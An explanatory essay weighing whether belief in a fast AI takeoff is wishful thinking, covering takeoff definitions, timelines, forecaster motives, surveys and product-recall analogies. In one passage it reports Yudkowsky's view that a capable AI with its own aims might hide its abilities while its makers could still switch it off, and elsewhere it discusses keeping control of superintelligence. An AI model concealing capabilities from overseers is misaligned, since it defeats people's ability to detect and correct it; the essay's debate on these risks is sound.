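# Is a fast AI takeoff a wishful fantasy, and is slow development the more comforting prospect?

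## What the two sides claim, and what "fast" and "slow" mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to what is usually called superintelligence. A human-level AI does most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people do. A superintelligence greatly outperforms people in nearly every intellectual field. People disagree about whether the transition would take hours, months or decades, and about how much the speed matters.

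The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, debated its speed in a long series of blog posts. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people contributing inventions over decades. In a post of 12 November he granted that tools which improve one another can produce a burst of progress, but added that such bursts usually run out quickly. Yudkowsky expected a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated the gradual case in an essay called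 "Takeoff Speeds", and he has been Yudkowsky's main opponent on the subject since.

### Four claims in one exchange

Critics often call belief in a sudden leap to superintelligence a wish-fulfilment fantasy. They add that anyone who really fears AI should hope for slow development, because it would let societies deal with AI as they deal with other faulty products: somebody notices a harm, engineers find the cause, the maker recalls and repairs the product, and regulators change the rules. The reply is that a human-level system could do AI research, use it to improve itself, and become impossible to correct before people had completed that process even once. On this view, people should focus on one decisive event and on getting everything right before it happens.

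An opinion piece in The Blaze dismisses the fast takeoff as a "fantasy", a "conspicuously neat" story without friction, and contrasts it with the printing press and the steam engine, which took decades or generations to have their effects. The story's neatness bears on why people like it, while the steam engine bears on how fast technologies spread. The writer conflates the two questions, as most people do in this argument. On the other side, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the loop will end in models capable enough to make today's arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. The group accepts, with some reservations, that the public sees it as the "AI will be fast" people.

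At least four separate claims are in play here:

1. People believe in a fast takeoff because it satisfies a wish.
2. Whoever fears AI should prefer a slow takeoff.
3. A human-level system could improve itself rapidly.
4. A single event is therefore the right thing to focus on.

The claim about wishes is psychological, so facts about computer chips can't settle it. The claim about what a fearful person should prefer compares two futures, and it can be true whichever one is coming. Whether a system could improve itself rapidly is a forecast about technology and about how research works. The last claim is advice on where to put effort, and its "therefore" needs more support, because rapid self-improvement alone does not show that everything important gets settled at one place and one time.

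A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, an engineer at an AI company might think her employer's models will soon do most of its research, and that the transition to superintelligence will take under a year if nobody interferes. Because she thinks such rapid self-improvement is possible, she prefers a slow takeoff and wants governments to stretch the transition over ten years. The critic and the believer in the exchange above both talk as though nobody could hold these two views together.

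Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, holds a view close to hers. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written by two people outside the company, reconstructs its strategy from his public statements. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a human-level system.) Altman allows that the takeoff could be slow or fast, and says that he and many colleagues think a slow one is safer. A reader objected in the comments that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology and only a little on what companies decide. That seems right, but people can still prefer a slow takeoff even if they can't choose it.

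Some people combine these views differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, accepts rapid self-improvement but does not concentrate on a single event. It lists a series of "grand challenges" that the acceleration would bring, including the rights of digital beings, the division of newly valuable resources in space, and the effect of AI on how societies find out what is true. Forethought agrees with believers in a fast takeoff that there would be no time for slow trial and error, and it expects time to run out on a long list of decisions. Conversely, someone who thinks self-improvement will be slow may still fear one catastrophe above all others, such as one involving an AI system with a part in launching nuclear weapons.

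It isn't obvious that people who fear AI should want a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes what each speed would mean for warning and control. In a slow takeoff, people see the transformation coming. They can test systems a little below human ability, watch how they behave, and involve governments. But the outcome then depends on the usual disorganized competition among companies and states, and no one has firm control. In a fast takeoff, there is hardly any warning, and researchers must have the theory of how to make AI safe ready in advance, without a chance to experiment. But whoever builds the first such system controls the whole process and can do the right thing without lobbying anyone. So a person who trusted the likely winner and despaired of politics could coherently fear AI and still want a fast takeoff,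 though I doubt many people reason this way.

### Two ways to measure the speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions of fast and slow takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, based on how long the takeoff lasts. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The distinction matters in practice because the length of a takeoff limits what anyone could do during it. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The guide's writer went through Bostrom's argument step by step and remained unconvinced.

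Christiano measures takeoff speed by growth in world output. He calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects a similar pattern earlier, with an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

A doubling time implies a growth rate. If output grows at a steady yearly rate *g* and doubles in *T* years, then (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

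| Time to double | Growth per year | Where the figure comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | roughly the present pace |
| 15 years | 4.7% | the shortest doubling so far, 1960 to 1975 |
| 8 years | 9.1% | Christiano's earlier stage |
| 4 years | 18.9% | must come first if the takeoff is "slow" |
| 2 years | 41.4% | must not come before the eight-year doubling |
| 1 year | 100% | the explosive stage |

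Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore fast in the everyday sense. It requires about four years of growth at 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. That is four times the pace of the best fifteen years on record. A critic who hopes slow development will allow time to find and fix faults has almost certainly not pictured growth this fast.

In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of output has taken since the year 0. The first eight took 1,000, about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and later ones took 20 years or more. Growth sped up greatly, yet no doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it. Records like this lead gradualists to expect intermediate stages. But the acceleration stopped about fifty years ago, so nobody can simply extend the trend to an AI takeoff.

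Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output in older history for periods that would fail a test like Christiano's, where output doubled without first having doubled over a stretch four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one, though the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 come close. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before, but an earlier doubling means the period passes the test. Output had also been falling between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery.

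Bostrom measures takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, while Christiano measures it by the growth of world output, so the same events can get different labels. Suppose world output stands at 100 in January 2030, and AI systems short of human level spread through offices, factories and laboratories. Output grows about 19% a year and reaches 200 in January 2034, when a company finishes the first human-level system. Eighteen months later, in July 2035, there is a superintelligence, and output begins to double every year. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate because the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took eighteen months. Christiano would call it slow because output had already doubled over four years before the first one-year doubling began.

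If the laboratories make the same progress but regulators now keep the new systems out of hospitals and off the roads, output grows at 3% a year and reaches about 113 by January 2034. The human-level system still arrives on the same day and the superintelligence still follows eighteen months later, and then output doubles within a year. This change makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's definition but doesn't affect its speed by Bostrom's.

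Yudkowsky thinks regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until very late, and that a capable system with its own aims might hide its abilities while its makers could still switch it off. In either case, economic growth would look unremarkable until the end.

The test can also give the wrong answer when no regulator or deceit is involved. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI may develop gradually and still contribute little to total output until it is close to transforming everything. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. After two years, the world economy is only 16% larger, and AI makes up about 9% of it. About six weeks later, a twelve-month period begins in which total output doubles, with no four-year doubling before it, even though AI has grown at the same rate throughout. If AI grows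 threefold a year instead, a four-year doubling does come first.

How long a takeoff lasts is the more direct measure of whether people could notice and correct faults, while growth in output roughly indicates how much warning they would get beforehand. A usable convention is to call a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to months, too short for institutions to respond, and slow if it lasts years or more, with large visible effects before the most capable systems exist. The eighteen months in the example are a borderline case, because a company could withdraw a product in that time but a legislature might not manage to pass a law.

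### Timelines, continuity and concentration

People regularly confuse the speed of a takeoff with how soon it starts. A timeline is the time from now until human-level AI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats the speed of later gains as a separate source of disagreement among experts. The timelines it collects vary widely. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, a large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. None of these dates indicates how long it would then take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Someone may expect human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence thirty years later, or expect human-level AI no earlier than 2090 and superintelligence within days of it.

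In the same survey, the forecasts for ability and economic effect are decades apart. The median is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though Sarma and colleagues warn that the wording of such questions alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

Some people do think that timelines and takeoff speed are linked in practice. Altman favours an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because of what the field calls a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that AI developers have not yet put to use. If human-level AI comes late, more of this hardware may be available, and a new method could exploit all of it at once. The two writers who reconstruct his case concede that a late start with an equally slow takeoff would be better still. They present the early start as worth accepting only if it really does make the takeoff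 slower. The argument depends on predictions about hardware and how companies behave, and a person can reject those predictions while agreeing that slow is safer than fast.

Continuity is a separate matter, and probably the one that causes the most confusion. Progress is continuous if it comes without large jumps relative to its inputs (computing power, data and research effort). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, makes separate assumptions about timelines, acceleration and continuity. The paper considers it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and that AI systems which automate research will help produce more and better AI systems in a runaway loop. It assumes that general capabilities will not leap ahead while the inputs rise gradually, but it does not assume any limit on the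 rate of progress in calendar time.

A small calculation shows how these assumptions fit together. Suppose each tenfold increase in research input raises capability by exactly one step. While people do the research, each step takes three years, so ten steps take thirty. Then suppose AI systems take over the research, and each step halves the time needed for the next. The first step still takes three years, but all ten take just under six. The last five take about 66 days, and the tenth takes roughly two. Capability plotted against research input on a logarithmic scale is still a straight line, but anyone following the news would see three quiet years and then very rapid progress near the end. The halving is an assumption, and whether anything like it would happen depends on how AI research works.

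Continuity offers some comfort. Shah and colleagues infer from it that developers can test their safety methods as capabilities rise, and need to plan only for the next few steps rather than for arbitrarily powerful machines. Acceleration is less comforting, because they think it may leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react, so AI systems may have to do part of the safety work themselves. Their plan covers systems up to about the level of the top one percent of skilled adults and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later, so it deals much more with the approach to a takeoff and its beginning than with its later stages.

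Yudkowsky doubts that even a smooth curve would feel smooth to the people living through it. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates his point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate of progress is the same.

The remaining confusion is between speed and concentration, meaning whether one project gets far ahead of everyone else. Much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about concentration. Their word for the disputed event, "foom", means a local explosion in which one small project quickly outgrows the rest of the world. When Hanson later reviewed Bostrom's book, he again attacked the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

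In these arguments, a fast takeoff tends to come with concentrated control, since a leader who improves in days leaves rivals no time to copy. But either can happen without the other. A dozen companies with similar methods and hardware might all pass from human-level AI to superintelligence within the same six months, which would be a fast takeoff with nobody in sole command. A single government might keep a monopoly through a takeoff of thirty years. The advice to focus on one decisive event therefore depends on concentrated control as well as speed. If the dozen companies reach superintelligence together, there are at least a dozen events to worry about, and a safe outcome at one company does not by itself protect anyone from the other eleven.

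## Is belief in a fast takeoff wishful thinking?

The best-known form of the accusation of wishful thinking comes from Sigmund Freud's short book about religion, *The Future of an Illusion* (1928). Freud called a belief an illusion when a wish is a leading reason why someone holds it. He distinguished illusions from errors, and counted Aristotle's false belief that vermin grew out of dung as an error because he saw no wish behind it. A middle-class girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her has an illusion, though it could still come true, since such marriages occasionally happen.

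The philosopher Jonathan Lear, writing about Freud, argues that the fault in wishful thinking is the believer's mistake about why he holds his belief. People take their beliefs to be responses to the way the world is, so someone who believes something because of an unconscious wish is wrong about his reasons, even if the belief happens to be true. Even if everyone who believes in a fast takeoff does so because they want one, a fast takeoff could still happen.

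### How people could wish for something they fear

Many believers in a fast takeoff dread it. Yudkowsky, for example, expects it to end in human extinction. Such dread is evidence against wishful thinking but doesn't rule it out, because a frightening belief can also be pleasing in some ways.

A fast takeoff can appeal to someone tired of elections, debts and climate negotiations, because none of them would matter afterward. It can also make a few people feel important. If everything depends on how one project builds one machine, then a young AI safety researcher is among the most important people who ever lived. The technical problem she works on might also have a single solution, which nobody expects of poverty or war. And if the machine turns out well, it may cure every disease and put off death indefinitely.

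Not all of this requires speed. A thirty-year-old who wants to escape old age could be content with a twenty-year takeoff. For a few people to play a decisive part, one project has to get far ahead of the rest. Only a fast takeoff offers the clean break, whose appeal is criticized by Stephen Pimentel, the engineer who wrote the opinion piece in The Blaze. He finds the shape of the apocalypse satisfying as well as terrifying, and he calls the fast takeoff a pseudo-messianic myth. In his account, people use it to replace decades of work on institutions with a simple horror story.

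This theory is psychologically plausible, but if hopeful believers are wishing for utopia and frightened ones are wishing for a clean break or an important role, then no attitude towards the takeoff could count against it. To show wishful thinking, a critic needs to find behaviour that a disinterested person wouldn't show, such as unusual carelessness with evidence.

### The charge in print

For decades, critics have mocked the singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, as "the rapture of the nerds." *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), an article in the magazine Current Affairs, mostly criticizes misplaced attention. It attacks wealthy technologists who worry about a sudden explosion in machine learning but ignore the companies that already use AI to spy on and manipulate people. One of its examples is the investor Peter Thiel, who said that people think far too much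 about climate change and far too little about AI.

Others have suspected a financial motive. A commenter on a web forum suggested that rapid takeoff was a fundraising ploy, since a big, frightening and conceivable event would attract donations. Another doubted this, because an institute seeking donors would do better to be enthusiastic about the singularity. A third recalled that the institute in question had tried enthusiasm first and turned to warnings later. But a fundraising ploy would not be wishful thinking, because a wishful thinker fully believes his own story and someone using a ploy need not.

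The essayist Freddie deBoer has written the fullest account of the motives for this belief. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, he took human existence to span 300,000 years and put the chance that a 100-year lifetime would overlap with the most important period in that span at 0.33%. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to remake civilization soon should suspect that they have a deep need to feel important, and he named a long list of people who should examine themselves.

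The list includes both Yudkowsky and Hanson, who disagreed about the speed of a takeoff. A need to live in important times might explain why both expected a transformation, but it can't explain why one of them expected it to be fast.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and was also on the list, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He first corrected the arithmetic (100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%) and then criticized the method. He argued that dividing a lifetime by the age of the species makes sense for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century, but not for inventions, which are far more common in some centuries than in others. A better measure would be the share of all technological and economic progress that falls within a lifetime. Counting each doubling of output equally, Alexander estimated that about 15% of that progress had happened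 since deBoer was born. History contains two changes on the scale he had in mind, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which gives about a 30% chance (2 × 15%) of another in a lifetime.

That number is only a starting point, and Alexander thinks observation should quickly replace it. The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure.

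deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answered that growth has slowed since about 1970 and may slow further. A person taken from 1910 to 1960 would find indoor plumbing, electric light, refrigerators, cars and antibiotics, and infant deaths down from about 15% to 2.6%. A person taken from 1960 to 2010 would find nicer versions of the same things. This is a fair point about history, but Alexander's 15% already covers the slow period, since deBoer was born after it began. The reply damages the estimate only if progress slows a good deal more.

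Neither man's arithmetic bears on the speed of a takeoff. Alexander noted that agriculture and industry took a very long time to transform the world, so a 30% chance of a change that large is compatible with either a slow or a fast takeoff. He did not address motive. deBoer had already done so, attributing the desire for an AI deliverance to "very naked psychological needs". In his view, many people yearn for a "great fissure" in their lives that permanently divides before from after, and AI gives otherwise rational people an excuse to believe one is coming.

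deBoer developed this in a later essay, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, where he blamed the excitement on a broad dissatisfaction with modern life and the natural tendency of conscious beings to think their own time is special. In the talk about technology, he heard people asking to be freed from pointless meetings, student loans and commuter traffic, and then from disease, ageing and death. He compared them to earlier believers in a great transformation, including the Xhosa, who suffered a famine after a teenage girl convinced them that slaughtering their cattle would bring rebirth and drive out the British.

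If people who expected the world to change completely have nearly always been wrong, this history gives some reason to be suspicious of a new prediction like theirs before looking at its details. How much depends on which earlier predictions are comparable. The Xhosa prophecy rested on a vision, while forecasts about AI rest at least partly on measurements that other people can check. deBoer's other example, the Human Genome Project, is closer to the AI case. Well-informed scientists expected it to transform medicine and human life quickly, and the results fell far short.

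The charge also fits Alexander less well than deBoer implies. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander forecasts how long it would take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. He expects a transformation and may well want one, but his median estimate is that the takeoff would last about four years.

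### The comfort of gradual change

Gradualists can also be accused of wishful thinking. People whose careers, savings and habits depend on the present order have an obvious reason to hope it will last. If AI develops gradually, courts, regulators and engineers can presumably deal with it as they dealt with cars and medicines, and nobody has to take frightening steps now.

Some readers turned the charge of wishful thinking back on deBoer in comments on his essays. One wrote below *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that it is more comforting to expect a future like the present than to think of all the wonders one won't live to see. Another, below *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, wondered whether deBoer was projecting his own urge to believe that the present is an ordinary stretch of history. Pimentel's writing also gives some support to the charge that expecting slow change is comforting.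 After listing past panics over new technologies, he writes that "the world adapts", and he sees little reason to think this time is different.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make a longer case against such confidence. They survey the arguments of people who doubt the dangers of AI and classify each by the mistake they think it contains. One group of sceptics trusts that people will adapt as they have before and that developers can fix problems along the way. The paper calls this waiting an "illusory luxury", like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy set out to reveal the sceptics' motivations, at least implicitly, but later concede that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden motive. The concession is sensible, and it limits their survey to the arguments, which they can assess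 without knowing anyone's motives.

The opposite charge, that belief in a slow takeoff is wishful thinking, has two problems. First, a slow takeoff is not always a comforting idea. Christiano's version is fast by everyday standards, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out that even a takeoff of ten or twenty years would be short for a change that affects so many parts of society. The charge works only against gradualists who also claim that familiar institutions will cope. Second, deBoer, whose readers made the charge against him, doesn't seem to hold his view because it is soothing. He expects no colonies among the stars and no escape from death, which he thinks will come far too soon for nearly everyone.

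### When a motive should change anyone's mind

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The writer C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to a common version, in which a person assumes his opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining why the opponent believes it. Both sides of the takeoff argument do this. Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on computer chips, experiments and ideas, not on whether the people predicting it want it to happen.

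Guessing at motives is also unreliable. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer discussed an essay by Yascha Mounk, a political writer who thinks AI will divide history in two. deBoer supposed that Mounk was defensive because he now had AI do most of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note accepting that this was untrue. Most guesses about motives are harder to deny, and nobody could correct a mistaken guess about an unconscious wish in the same way, because the person accused wouldn't know whether they had the wish.

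Even so, motives sometimes matter a great deal. Most people can't judge for themselves how quickly AI might improve itself, so they have to rely on what informed people tell them. Such testimony is weaker evidence when the speaker would have said the same thing even if it were false.

If some forecasters predict a fast takeoff because they want one, their predictions are weaker evidence that it will happen. Suppose a listener gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance, then hears a forecaster predict one. She thinks forecasters who follow the evidence would predict a fast takeoff 60% of the time if one were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. The prediction therefore triples her odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which raises her probability to 25%. Now suppose she learns that half of all forecasters want a fast takeoff and would predict it whatever the evidence. The chance of hearing the prediction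 becomes 80% if a fast takeoff is coming and 60% if it isn't, so her probability rises only to about 13%. If all forecasters made the prediction regardless of the evidence, her probability would stay at 10%.

At worst, learning that the believers are wishful takes her from 25% back to the 10% she started with. It can't take her lower, because testimony that carries no information isn't evidence for the opposite view. A critic who shows that all the believers are wishful gives people a good reason to stop deferring to them, but no evidence about how fast AI will improve. Likewise, if a gradualist reassures people because he needs reassurance himself, that is a reason to stop deferring to him, but it isn't evidence for a fast takeoff.

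Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence when they share a wish. It would be impressive if fifty forecasters reached the same conclusion separately, but agreement among fifty friends who read the same blogs and hope for the same future may be little better evidence than one friend's opinion.

Wishes also affect how people look for evidence. People who want a conclusion to be true tend to stop looking once they find support for it, and to examine objections much more harshly than confirmations. Others can find signs of this behaviour, so it is a better basis for criticism than a guess about someone's inner life. deBoer thinks Alexander did this. In a long and careful post about companies that screen embryos for desirable traits, Alexander asked in passing whether people would still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070. deBoer was struck by how casual that remark was compared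 with the rigour of the rest of the post.

The observation is reasonable, but a single sentence on a side issue may rest on work the writer has done elsewhere. *My AI Opinions* gives arguments on both sides of most of its forecasts. In it, Alexander says nobody knows how fast self-improvement will go, and he lists a lack of computing power as something that could make it fizzle out. He may still have weighed these considerations badly, but a critic would have to show where.

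### Wanting slow and expecting slow

Critics who accuse believers in a fast takeoff of expecting what they want usually go on to tell people who fear AI to hope for slow development, and then predict it themselves. If they have no reason for that prediction beyond the hope, they are also guilty of wishful thinking.

A preference for a slow takeoff, however reasonable, is not evidence of how fast AI will develop, just as a patient's understandable hope that a lump is harmless doesn't affect the biopsy result. Pimentel's separate reasons for his forecast might be right or wrong, but they don't depend on his hopes. He argues that better chips still have to be manufactured, that supply chains take time, and that each new advance tends to need more effort than the last.

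Fear, as well as hope, can lead people to expect a fast takeoff. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that because nobody knows how fast the takeoff will be, it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. That can be good advice even when the worst case is improbable, just as it makes sense to insure a house though most insured houses never catch fire. But someone who spends years preparing for a disaster can easily come to feel that it is likely.

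Hopes do affect outcomes when people act on them. The forum commenter who mentioned the fundraising ploy also objected that AI need not develop quickly if people want it to go slowly, and that a more united society could probably go as slowly as it liked. This is a better argument than hoping because it explains how people's preference could affect the pace. It still needs evidence that governments and companies would agree to slow down and keep to the agreement.

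### What the two sides say they disagree about

If hopes and fears mostly shaped people's views about AI, we might expect them to argue largely about what is good or bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what they do argue about, using transcripts of episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's interview guests include many AI researchers and executives.

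Two language models separately read a summary of each guest's statements on the risks and effects of AI and broke the reasoning into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models sorted premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations (statements about what is desirable). This process produced 1,943 conclusions, including 209 about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Of those, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

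Koçak and colleagues then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same person. In 82% of the 9,182 resulting pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For these, they used the models to look for root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. Comparing these with how often each kind of premise appears in the arguments shows which kinds are disproportionately the source of disagreement.

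| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two thirds of the guests' root disagreements are about how things work and what will happen, and a small share are about definitions. The guests talk about facts more than anything else but seldom disagree over them.

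One of the pairs disagrees in almost exactly the way people disagree about takeoff. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told Fridman that developers can manage the catastrophic risks through gradual, repeated improvement. Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey of sceptics, said that nobody could guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will become capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether people could recover from a failure, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to disasters with no second chance. Four other disagreements between them follow from the one about gradual arrival.

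None of this measures motives. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse the reasoning people express, which may not be the reasoning that led to the opinion, and that they make no claims about why people argue as they do. A wishful thinker usually gives a forecast, as everyone else does, and seldom offers the wish as a premise.

The method might even hide wishful thinking. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left out at least one premise, and the models supplied what was missing on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. If someone jumped to a conclusion because he liked it, the models would supply a respectable reason for it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they could only judge whether the reconstruction matched what the guest had said. One interviewer also chose the guests, and the counts are of pairs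 of arguments, so a guest who offered many arguments counts for more than one who offered few.

The study does give both sides a more useful option than diagnosing each other. They can test causal claims through research and check forecasts against what happens. deBoer has moved in this direction. According to Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he has offered Alexander a bet that the economy will remain basically normal through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, output, wages and inequality.

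The bet is much better than an argument about psychological needs, but it tests how soon AI disrupts the economy and has little to do with how fast a takeoff would be. deBoer could also win without refuting Alexander. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and that it may well take another ten years before AI does half of them. A normal economy in early 2029 is about what one would expect from those figures.

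### Whether hopes and forecasts go together

Surveys could show whether people who want a fast takeoff are more likely to expect one, but the available results only cover related questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, 68% of those who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 41% of those who had thought about it a lot. The researchers who had thought about it a lot were also more likely to give a serious chance to an extremely bad outcome.

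This seems to count against the idea that people dwell on superintelligence because they enjoy the prospect. But the people who think about it most may have been worried to begin with, according to the survey report. The comparison is about how good or bad the outcome would be, so it doesn't show whether hopeful researchers expect a faster takeoff than pessimistic ones.

A survey of the Swedish public offers ambiguous evidence that people expect slow AI development because it is more comforting. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that about a third of respondents expected harms such as mass unemployment, a decline of democracy or uncontrollable superintelligence, and that they generally placed these further in the future. Many thought uncontrollable superintelligence was more than twenty years away. Fear may have led people to expect these harms later, but many respondents also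 put human-level AI, which is not obviously a harm, more than twenty years away. They may simply have thought that both would be hard to build.

To test this properly, researchers would ask the same people how much they would welcome a superintelligence, how long they think it would take to get there from human-level AI, and how well they expect it to turn out. Even a strong link between the answers would be hard to interpret, because the forecast could produce the hope. Someone who expects a slow takeoff, for example, may be hopeful because he thinks there will be time to correct mistakes. To find out whether hope affects the forecast, researchers would have to ask people about their hopes first, give them new evidence about the speed of AI research, and see whether those who wanted a particular answer changed their forecasts less when the evidence went against it.

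## How recalls and feedback make dangerous products safer

Critics who tell people to hope for slow AI development usually assume that societies would deal with dangerous AI as they have dealt with dangerous cars, drugs and aircraft. Their argument has five premises:

1. Makers can't foresee every fault in a new product, so many faults appear only when people use it.
2. When a fault hurts someone, investigators can usually find the cause and engineers can repair it. Customers, courts and regulators give the maker reasons to do so.
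3. Each failure harms a limited number of people, and everyone else survives to learn from it.
4. AI resembles other products in all these respects.
5. The more slowly AI develops, the more faults people can correct before it becomes extremely powerful.

If all of this is true, anyone who fears AI has a good reason to prefer slow development. The history of engineering supports most of what the argument assumes about ordinary products, and the dispute is mainly about whether AI resembles them. If it doesn't, slow development may be much less useful, because having twenty years to correct a fault helps little if people can't see it.

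### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went through every stage of correction, from the first sign of harm to a repair, a penalty for the maker and new rules.

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Divers recovered the flight data recorder within days, and suspicion soon fell on software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it seemed to be rising too far. The software relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. In November, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told pilots how to respond. Boeing began working on a fix, but airlines kept flying the plane.

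On 10 March 2019, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX after another false reading, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, and on 18 November 2020 the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again. In December, Congress tightened the rules for certifying new aircraft. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

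The process worked, in that Boeing repaired the fault and airlines fly the 737 MAX today. But 346 people died, 157 of them after Boeing had started work on the repair.

Delays like these matter more when a technology changes quickly. Suppose some quantity doubles every four months, or about 122 days. It would roughly double in the 132 days between the two crashes (2^(132/122) ≈ 2.1), and grow about seventyfold in the 751 days from the first crash to the American clearance (2^(751/122) ≈ 71).

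This calculation only illustrates timing. An AI company with seventy times as much computing power or seventy times as many users wouldn't necessarily make products that were seventy times as dangerous, or more dangerous at all. But the 737 MAX that returned to service was the same aircraft with better software. A company that released a new AI model every four months would release six in those 751 days, and a repair designed for the original model might not work on the sixth.

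Some stages could go faster with AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off immediately, and engineers may be able to use AI to look for faults. But finding the cause could take longer, since it is usually harder to explain why a large neural network did something than why a sensor failed.

### Why gradualists expect AI to be correctable

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, made a very general case for correction in *An Outside View of AI Control*, a 2017 post collected in *Our Future*. An outside view predicts a new case from similar past ones. Hanson considered how people would keep control of software in a mostly peaceful world where it does nearly every job and no single project suddenly outgrows all the others.

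He compared the problem to controlling organizations. Over thousands of years, people have had to learn to control rulers, guilds, firms and government agencies, many of which drifted into serving themselves. People sometimes designed controls in advance or tried them on a small scale, but they made most improvements after seeing how real organizations misbehaved. Someone in the year 1000 who thought hard about how to control a modern government agency would have achieved very little, and it wasn't too late to start once such agencies existed.

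Hanson expected the losses to fall mainly on people who had chosen to rely on the software. If a firm lets an AI make its main decisions, its investors may lose their money, and a person who lets an AI choose whom to date may have some bad dates. These people have a strong reason to demand better controls, while the rest of the world is mostly unaffected. He thought most software would do narrow jobs, where the usual risk is that it does them badly. Broad jobs such as management, law and government would be harder cases, and he expected people to take extra care with them.

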